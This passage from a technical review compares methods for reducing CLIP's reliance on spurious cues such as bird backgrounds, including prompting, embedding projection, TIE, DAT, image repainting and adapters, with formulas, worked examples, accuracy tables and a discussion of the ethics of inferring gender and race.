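Naming the cues reduced false detections in all three models, but partly because the models answered yes less often. With the full list, Llama-3.2 recognised 73.3% of objects that appeared with their usual cue, down from 95.1%. Describing the picture first also reduced false detections, but it widened the recognition gap in every model. Perhaps a model that leaves an object out of its description is then less likely to report it.

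Naming only the strongest cue was the best of these compromises. It halved Qwen2-VL's false detections and lowered its recognition by at most three points, but it didn't close the recognition gap. Hosseini and colleagues found that cue by testing pictures from the same dataset, which an ordinary user couldn't do.

One group of researchers concluded that prompting can't remove the reliance on cues. To see where it comes from, they trained simple classifiers on the output of an image encoder, without a language model, and found a recognition gap of about 6 points, similar to Qwen2-VL's. So some of the problem is already in the image features before the model reads the question. Prompting CLIP has the same limitation because it doesn't change the image embedding.

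The comparison with CLIP is loose, though, because Hosseini and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about one object, whereas PerceptionCLIP compares several classes with the same context in each text. The three models are also small and date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how today's best models respond to a warning. The more recent Qwen3.5 still had a recognition gap of about 10 points with plain questions, but Hosseini and colleagues didn't try the other prompts on it.

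### Inferring gender and race

On CelebA, PerceptionCLIP infers a person's gender, and in some tests also their race, from a photograph, using a fixed list of two genders and three races. These lists have no empty value, unlike the ones GPT-4 wrote for satellite images. Because the probabilities for each attribute must add up to 1, the method has no way to indicate that none of the listed values fits.

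An and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that gender and race are sensitive attributes. They say they use both "strictly as example contextual attributes", only to study and improve classification, and that this use doesn't endorse any racial or gender bias.

Good intentions don't answer the objection to inferring gender or race from a photograph. A photograph shows how someone looks, which may not match their gender or how they would describe their race. The program assigns these labels without the person's input, to help decide something else, such as hair colour. An and colleagues see an advantage in letting users view the context the program inferred. This is harmless for a background, but for race the program produces a sensitive label for each person, which somebody could store or use for another purpose. High accuracy on CelebA doesn't resolve the objection, because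 the dataset's gender labels have only two values.

The main reply is that gender can still affect the decision when the prompt omits it. The image embedding contains gender, and a class-only prompt such as "a photo of a celebrity with blond hair" can match women better than men. Measuring whether accuracy differs between men and women also requires some record of each person's gender. This is a good argument for testing a classifier with gender labels, but a weaker one for inferring the gender of everyone it classifies. That inference is justified only if it makes the classifier fairer, and on CelebA, naming gender helped some backbones and not others.

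The averaging rule avoids part of the objection because it combines the texts for "female" and "male" in advance and uses the same class vectors for everyone, without estimating anyone's gender. The categories are still fixed, but no individual has to be placed in one. At temperature 1, PerceptionCLIP's two steps reduce to a single sum, so it doesn't need to output a gender either, but the sum still gives more weight to the gender that better matches the picture.

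Equal accuracy across groups is also only one meaning of fairness. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies image search, where a model ranks pictures by how well they match a text query. A search for "a photo of a doctor" returns disproportionately many men. Every man in the results may really be a doctor, but women are still underrepresented.

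Their measure, MaxSkew, therefore looks at the 1,000 best-ranked pictures for neutral queries. In its usual form, it compares each group's share of the results with a target share:

$$\text{MaxSkew}=\max_{a}\,\log\frac{\text{share of group } a \text{ in the results}}{\text{target share of group } a}.$$

A value of 0 means every group has its target share. With the ViT-B/16 backbone, CLIP's value for gender was 0.218 on FairFace, a collection of face photographs. This corresponds to one gender having about 24% more than its target share, or 62% of the results if the target is half.

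A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. It could recognise blond hair equally well in men and women but return mostly men in a search for doctors, or return equal numbers of men and women but get many of their hair colours wrong.

Context prompts are also less suited to search. Classification compares several texts with one picture, so naming the person's gender in every text can cancel its effect on the comparison. Search instead ranks many pictures against one text, and a picture of a man keeps any advantage his gender gives it for the word "doctor". Adding "female" to the query would change the results, but also what the user asked for. Better worst-group accuracy on CelebA is therefore no evidence that a search engine built on the same model would show men and women more equally.

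## How much more is gained by editing embeddings or training?

A prompt changes only the text that CLIP compares with a picture. Other methods edit the embeddings, repaint the picture, or train a small network on top of CLIP. Some reach 80% to 90% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, far higher than context prompts do, but most of those use labelled pictures at some stage. Methods without labels do only a little better than averaging over contexts, and only on some backbones.

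### Projecting the cue out of the texts

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, first measured how similar the class prompts are to texts about each background. The landbird prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with a text about land and 0.66 with one about water, while the waterbird prompt had 0.65 and 0.70. Each bird's text embedding thus already reflects some of its usual background.

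Their remedy is to remove that part. If the columns of a matrix $A$ are the embeddings of the texts about the cue, the projection is

$$P_0=I-A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top,$$

and the program uses $P_0t_y$ in place of the class embedding $t_y$. The result is at right angles to every text in $A$. If the background part of an image embedding lay entirely in the directions those texts span, it would no longer affect the class scores.

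A handful of texts describes a background only roughly, so Chuang and colleagues added a calibration step. It uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the cue, such as "a photo of a landbird" with land and with water, which should become nearly identical once the cue is gone. If there are $n$ pairs and $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two embeddings of pair $i$, the calibrated matrix is

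$$P^*=P_0\Big(I+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\delta_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

The inverse shrinks an embedding's components along the directions in which the pairs differ. If all the differences lie along one direction and the sum, multiplied by $\lambda/n$, has size 9 there, a tenth of the component along that direction remains. This requires no training or images.

On Waterbirds, plain projection raised RN50's worst-group accuracy from 39.6% to 48.1%, and calibration raised it to 74.0%. For ViT-L/14, projection raised it from 45.3% to 61.4%, and calibration raised it to 68.8%. On CelebA, calibration added 6 points for RN50 and 3 for ViT-L/14. Plain projection apparently cut RN50's worst-group accuracy from 75.9% to 61.4%, but that entry may be a copying error, because its worst-group accuracy, average and gap all match the projection results for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds.

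Lu and colleagues re-tested the calibrated version and got worst-group accuracies of 64.80% with RN50, 54.99% with ViT-B/32 and 58.56% with ViT-L/14, which are 14 to 29 points above their class-only baselines. The method failed on ALIGN, where worst-group accuracy fell from 47.50% to 28.35%, and on skin lesions, where it halved.

### Removing it from the image instead

RoboShot, the method of Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, edits the image embedding and gets its list of cues from a language model. The program asks, for instance, what the spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds are, and receives answers such as "water background" and "land background". It subtracts one text embedding from the other and scales the difference to length 1, which gives a harmful direction $v$. Asking for the true differences gives helpful directions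 $u$, for example from "long beak" and "short beak". It then changes the image embedding $x$ in two steps:

$$x\leftarrow x-\langle x,v\rangle v,\qquad x\leftarrow x+\langle x,u\rangle u.$$

This removes everything along $v$ and doubles everything along $u$.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 27.9% to 54.4% with ViT-B/32 and from 27.3% to 45.2% with ViT-L/14. Most of the gain with ViT-B/32 came from removal, which reached 50.4% by itself, while boosting alone reached 30.2%. The gain also depended on the quality of the answers, with accuracy reaching 54.4% using ChatGPT's but only 32.4% to 39.9% using those of three weaker language models.

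Lu and colleagues argue that editing only the texts risks putting them out of line with the images. For plain projection, this distinction is smaller than it sounds. A projection matrix $P$ is symmetric, so

$$\langle Px,t_y\rangle=\langle x,Pt_y\rangle.$$

Projecting directions out of the image embedding gives the same scores as projecting them out of the class text embeddings, as long as the program doesn't rescale the text embeddings afterwards. So RoboShot and plain text projection differ mainly in which directions they remove and in RoboShot's boosting step.

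### Projection and translation in two dimensions

Lu and colleagues propose a different edit, which they call TIE (text prompt based image embedding translation). Let $v_a$ be the embedding of a text about background $a$, scaled to length 1. For an image $h$ with that background, the program computes

$$h\leftarrow h-\lambda_a v_a,\qquad \lambda_a=\mathbb{E}\big[\langle h,v_a\rangle\big],$$

where the average runs over many images with the same background. Projection removes each picture's own component along $v_a$. Translation moves all pictures with one background by the same amount.

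In an invented example, an embedding's first coordinate is 1 for a water background and −1 for land, and its second is 0.5 for a waterbird and −0.5 for a landbird. The program adds the coordinates and answers "waterbird" if the sum is positive, so it misclassifies waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

If the text describes the background perfectly, its direction is (1, 0) for water and (−1, 0) for land. Both methods then set the first coordinate to zero, and all four answers are right. But suppose the text about water also suggests waterbirds and points along (0.8, 0.6), with the text about land pointing the opposite way. A waterbird on water, at (1, 0.5), has a component of 1.1 along that direction. Projection subtracts (0.88, 0.66) and leaves (0.12, −0.16). The average component of the two water pictures is 0.8, so translation subtracts (0.64, 0.48) and leaves (0.36, 0.02). These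 are the sums for all four pictures:

| Picture | Before | After projection | After translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1.50 | −0.04 | 0.38 |
| Landbird on water | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.62 |
| Waterbird on land | −0.50 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Landbird on land | −1.50 | 0.04 | −0.38 |

Projection corrects the errors on the two mismatched pictures but misclassifies the two ordinary ones, because it removes some information about the bird along with the water. It shrinks the difference between the two birds on water from 1 to 0.16. Translation leaves that difference at 1 and classifies all four pictures correctly.

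Projection can do better than translation because it also removes the scatter of real pictures around their group's average along the cue. Suppose the bird and background coordinates each average 1 or −1 and scatter around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. With the perfect direction, projection gets 84% right in the worst group and translation gets 76%. With the tilted direction, projection gets 58% and translation gets 73%. Lu and colleagues' published formula for projection gives different values, but it seems to contain a slip, because for a perfect direction it allows a higher accuracy than the bird coordinate alone could support. They also tested both methods on Waterbirds, using 36 pairs of single background phrases and 225 combinations of two phrases per background, and translation did clearly better.

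The average $\lambda_a$ could also cause errors. If nearly all the land pictures in the example showed landbirds, as in the Waterbirds training split, the shift would be too large and landbirds on land would be classified as waterbirds. Lu and colleagues found no significant difference in the average component between the two kinds of bird on either vision transformer. When they varied $\lambda_a$, the estimated value was close to the best one.

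### What knowing the background is worth

Expanding TIE's score shows what the method does to a prediction:

$$\langle h-\lambda_a v_a,\,t_y\rangle=\langle h,t_y\rangle-\lambda_a\langle v_a,t_y\rangle.$$

The last term is the same for every picture with background $a$, so TIE shifts each class's score by a fixed amount on each background. With two bird classes and two backgrounds, this is equivalent to using one cut-off for pictures on land and another for pictures on water.

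In the opening example, the duck in the forest scored 0.23 as a waterbird and 0.25 as a landbird. If we use Chuang and colleagues' cosines with land, 0.65 for waterbird and 0.75 for landbird, and assume $\lambda_a$ is 0.25, the correction lowers the scores to 0.0675 and 0.0625, so the duck is classified as a waterbird. The correction changes the comparison between classes because it subtracts more from the class whose text is more similar to the background, whereas the effect of a context phrase in the prompt can cancel out.

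TIE has to know which cut-off to apply. The full version gets the true background of every test image from a human label, while TIE* takes the background text that best matches the image. Lu and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

| Method | RN50 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-only | 35.36 | 41.37 | 31.93 |
| Calibrated text projection | 64.80 | 54.99 | 58.56 |
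| RoboShot | 26.61 | 54.41 | 45.17 |
| TIE* (inferred background) | 34.11 | 61.24 | 61.60 |
| TIE (true background) | 52.96 | 71.35 | 78.82 |

On ViT-L/14, knowing the true background adds 17 points. Correcting for a wrongly guessed background is worse than not correcting at all. In the two-dimensional example, when the program misidentifies the background of a waterbird on land as water, the image's value falls from −0.50 to −1.62.

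Without the labels, most of TIE's advantage disappears. TIE* scores about the same as averaging over contexts on the two vision transformers and slightly worse than class-only prompts on RN50. Its score also depends on the wording of the prompts. On ViT-B/32, the bare background label gave 56.14%, while an odd prefix about "a spurious feature" gave 67.60%.

It is unclear why RN50 reaches only 52.96% even with true backgrounds. Lu and colleagues suspect that the background's direction in the texts doesn't match its direction in this model's image embeddings. But calibrated text projection also takes its directions from texts, and it works best on RN50.

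On CelebA, where gender is easier to infer, TIE and TIE* both reached about 75% on RN50 and 83% on ViT-B/32. On ViT-L/14, TIE reached 84.60% and TIE* reached 81.98%. RoboShot was within about 2 points of TIE on all three models.

### Comparing the picture with labelled examples

Density-aware translation (DAT), by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, reached 83.33% on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, 4.5 points more than TIE. It needs reference images from every group, but not the background of the test image.

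For an image embedding $z$, the program finds its $k$ nearest neighbours in a group's reference set. Write $d_k(z)$ for the distance from $z$ to the $k$-th of them, and $d_k(o)$ for the same distance measured from a neighbour $o$. The measure of how isolated the image is, and the corrected score of the group, are

$$D_{y,a}(z)=\frac1k\sum_{o}\frac{d_k(z)}{d_k(o)},\qquad \tilde s(y,a;x)=\frac{s(y,a;x)}{\big(D_{y,a}(z)+\varepsilon\big)^{\lambda}},$$

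where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A value of $D$ near 1 means that the image is about as close to the reference images as they are to each other. A larger value means that it lies in a sparser region.

On Waterbirds, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10, which makes this correction very strong. The earlier waterbird on land scored 0.280 for "landbird on land" and 0.276 for "waterbird on land". If $D$ is 1.05 for the landbird group and 1.02 for the waterbird group, the program divides these scores by 1.63 and 1.22. The results are 0.172 and 0.226, so the waterbird label now scores clearly higher. A difference of only 0.15% between the two values of $D$ would have been enough to reverse the original order.

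The labelled pictures may therefore contribute more to the answer than the prompts do. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues could have settled this by reporting how well the reference images classify the birds without any text, but they don't. They used 56 reference images per group, 224 in all, including all 56 waterbirds on land in the training split. The labels can contain some errors, however, since assigning 15% of the reference images to the wrong group barely changed worst-group accuracy.

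A second version, DAT*, uses CLIP to infer the backgrounds of the reference images and reached 79.75%. It still needs those images to be labeled as waterbirds or landbirds, so unlike TIE*, it isn't label-free.

(The baselines in their main table come from Lu and colleagues, but some digits changed on the way. RoboShot's worst-group accuracy on RN50 became 69.60% instead of 26.61%, although the printed gap still fits the original.)

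One of their control experiments is more revealing about prompts than DAT itself. They centred the embeddings by subtracting the average, which takes a collection of images but no labels. If $\mu$ is the average image embedding, each text's score becomes

$$\langle h-\mu,t\rangle=\langle h,t\rangle-\langle\mu,t\rangle,$$

so, apart from any rescaling, every text loses the score it would get from an average picture. With class-only prompts, this simply shifts the cut-off between the two birds. Worst-group accuracy on ViT-L/14 rose from 31.93% to 53.66%, almost exactly what PerceptionCLIP reached in Lu and colleagues' test, though average accuracy fell by 8 points. This supports the suspicion that much of PerceptionCLIP's measured gain on that backbone could come from a general shift towards one class.

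Centring helped the group prompt rule even more. On ViT-L/14, it raised worst-group accuracy from 10.44% to 66.51%, which is higher than TIE* and slightly higher than averaging over contexts. Centring removes the advantage that high-scoring background phrases have under the group prompt rule.

### Changing the picture

*SegDebias* changes the image background instead of the embeddings. An object detector and a segmentation model find the bird. The method then adjusts the pixels outside the bird until the background's cosine similarity to each class text is the same to within 0.001. It then puts the bird back and classifies the image as usual.

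Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 45.3% to 71.6% with ViT-L/14, from 41.5% to 50.2% with ViT-B/32, and from 25.8% to 36.4% with ViT-B/16. Average accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points on the two smaller models. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.8% to 81.6% with ViT-L/14.

Blanking out the background on Waterbirds gave 56.5%, and filling it with noise gave 33.9%, worse than leaving it alone. An empty background apparently isn't neutral to CLIP. The user doesn't have to know which backgrounds cause errors, but the segmentation model must find the thing that defines the class. This is easy for a bird and harder for a quality with no outline, such as the kind of place a photo shows.

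*BiPrompt* (Gupta, Das and Sethi, 2026) also separates the object from its surroundings, then adjusts a few parameters for each test image. This moves the prediction for the whole image closer to the prediction for the object alone and further from the prediction for the background. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 40.0% to 66.6% with ViT-B/32 and from 32.9% to 60.1% with ViT-L/14. SEraser, the earlier method that BiPrompt extends, achieved most of this gain, reaching 65.3% and 58.9% in the same tests.

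BiPrompt's new treatment of the texts moves every class embedding part of the way towards their common average:

$$\hat t_y=\alpha t_y+(1-\alpha)\bar t.$$

The average adds the same amount to every class's score, so for a positive $\alpha$ this step can't change which class scores highest unless the program rescales the text embeddings afterwards. It is therefore an unlikely source of the remaining gain.

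### Training on top of CLIP

Ordinary training can lower worst-group accuracy. Zhang and Ré trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings of the Waterbirds training split. With RN50, its accuracy was 93.5% on average but only 7.9% in the worst group, because it learned the shortcut in the skewed data. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell from 74.0% with class-only prompts to 11.9% with the trained classifier.

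Their contrastive adapters avoid this. An adapter is a network of two layers that takes an image embedding and returns a new one, while CLIP itself stays unchanged. The training program picks an image $u$ that class-only prompts get wrong, such as a waterbird on land. It pairs this with images $p$ of the same class that the prompts get right, and with the most similar images $m$ of the other class. If $f$ is the adapter's output scaled to length 1, $P$ the number of same-class images and $\tau$ a temperature, the loss is

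$$\ell(u)=-\frac1P\sum_{p}\log\frac{e^{\langle f(u),f(p)\rangle/\tau}}{e^{\langle f(u),f(p)\rangle/\tau}+\sum_m e^{\langle f(u),f(m)\rangle/\tau}}.$$

Lowering the contrastive loss moves a misclassified waterbird closer to other waterbirds and away from the landbirds it resembles. A standard classification loss keeps every image near the text for its class. Training uses the prompts' mistakes in place of group labels, so it needs only the class of each image. Zhang and Ré did use group labels on a separate validation set to choose the settings.

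Training an adapter raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 36.6% to 83.7% with RN50 and from 25.7% to 86.9% with ViT-L/14. The adapter for ViT-L/14 has under 200,000 parameters. With 100 training images, one of them from the smallest group, accuracy still rose by about 21 points over class-only prompts. CLIP's image embeddings therefore contain most of the information needed to tell the birds apart on any background, and class-only prompts make poor use of it.

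In *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) showed that better prompts alone can extract much of that information. They had GPT-4o write 1,000 short captions for each kind of bird and each kind of scenery, then joined these at random into 10,000 descriptions in which all four groups were equally common. Using these descriptions instead of pictures, they trained a few artificial word vectors to put in front of names such as "waterbird, land", so that each description matched the prompt for its own group best. They then classified real pictures with the group prompt rule.

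This gave worst-group accuracies of 87.8% with ViT-L/14 and 84.0% with RN50. The same rule without the learned words got 47.2% and 44.4%. So prompts that name the bird and the background can work very well, but the words that make them work are vectors that no person would write. Naming the background also mattered during training. Learned prompts that named only the bird reached 71.5%. (Yang and colleagues print that figure, and the average beside it, for both backbones, so one of the two may be a copy.)

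The training used no images, but Yang and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on labelled validation images to decide when to stop it. In a stricter test on CelebA with RN50, they used average accuracy instead and paired hair colour with an attribute picked without knowledge of the bias. Worst-group accuracy was then between 80.7% and 86.7%, compared with 75.9% for class-only prompts.

Two methods from 2025 train with labelled pictures while adding very few parameters. Project-Probe-Aggregate removes the class directions from the image embeddings, so a classifier trained on what is left has to rely on the spurious cue. It uses that classifier to guess each picture's group, then trains a second, balanced classifier. GroupCoOp learns a separate text prompt for each group, so rare groups don't share a prompt with common ones.

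Zaazou and Thomas directly train models to give a bird the same representation whatever the background. With this training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds passes 90%, compared with about 51% for class-only prompts on the models they tested.

### What each method needs

The table gives worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14. The class-only column gives the baseline that each paper measured or reprinted. These baselines range from 25.7% to 45.3%, so small differences between methods from different papers mean little. RoboShot's figures may also come from a different set of images, because Adila and colleagues say they tested on all samples. "Embeddings" means the method needs only CLIP's output vectors, and "gradients" means it needs access to the model's internals.

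| Method | Labels | Pictures besides the test image | Access to CLIP | Class-only | With method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated text projection | None | None | Embeddings | 45.3 | 68.8 |
| RoboShot | None | None | Embeddings | 27.3 | 45.2 |
| TIE* | None | Unlabelled, for the average | Embeddings | 31.9 | 61.6 |
| TIE | Background of every test image | For the average | Embeddings | 31.9 | 78.8 |
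| DAT* | Class of reference images | Reference images | Embeddings | 31.9 | 79.8 |
| DAT | Class and background of reference images | 224 reference images | Embeddings | 31.9 | 83.3 |
| *SegDebias* | None | None | Gradients | 45.3 | 71.6 |
| BiPrompt | None | None | Gradients | 32.9 | 60.1 |
| Contrastive adapters | Class for training, group for validation | Training and validation sets | Embeddings | 25.7 | 86.9 |
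| Text-only training | Group for validation | Validation set | Gradients | 45.3 | 87.8 |

### Which of these are zero-shot?

Lu and colleagues argue that relying on class labels contradicts the idea of zero-shot classification. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues nevertheless call DAT zero-shot because it never updates the model and uses the reference images only to measure density. They add that competing methods aren't purely zero-shot either. TIE's public code computes its averages from the training split, PerceptionCLIP can use retrieved captions and a large language model to list its contexts, and one variant of RoboShot trains on unlabelled images and uses a small labelled validation set.

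They are right about the rivals, but DAT still isn't zero-shot, because every prediction uses pictures that somebody has labelled as waterbirds. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a picture the label of the most similar stored examples, doesn't update a model either, and nobody would call it zero-shot. DAT and DAT* are better described as few-shot methods and should be compared with methods that train on a few hundred labelled pictures. TIE differs because it uses no class labels, but it needs a label for the background of each picture it classifies.

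A stricter test is whether a method needs only the class names, a suspected cue and the picture itself. The methods that pass are calibrated text projection, RoboShot, *SegDebias*, BiPrompt and averaging over contexts. TIE* and centring come close, but they also need a collection of unlabelled pictures.

Three of these methods can be compared fairly directly on ViT-L/14, because their papers report the same class-only accuracy on Waterbirds, 45.3% in the worst group and 84.4% on average. Averaging over contexts raised worst-group accuracy to 64.6%, calibrated text projection to 68.8% and repainting the background to 71.6%. The lead of 4 to 7 points over averaging is uncertain, because averaging beat calibrated projection by more than 5 points on both vision transformers in Lu and colleagues' re-test. On RN50, averaging was 26 points worse, so calibrated projection is the better choice for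 that backbone.
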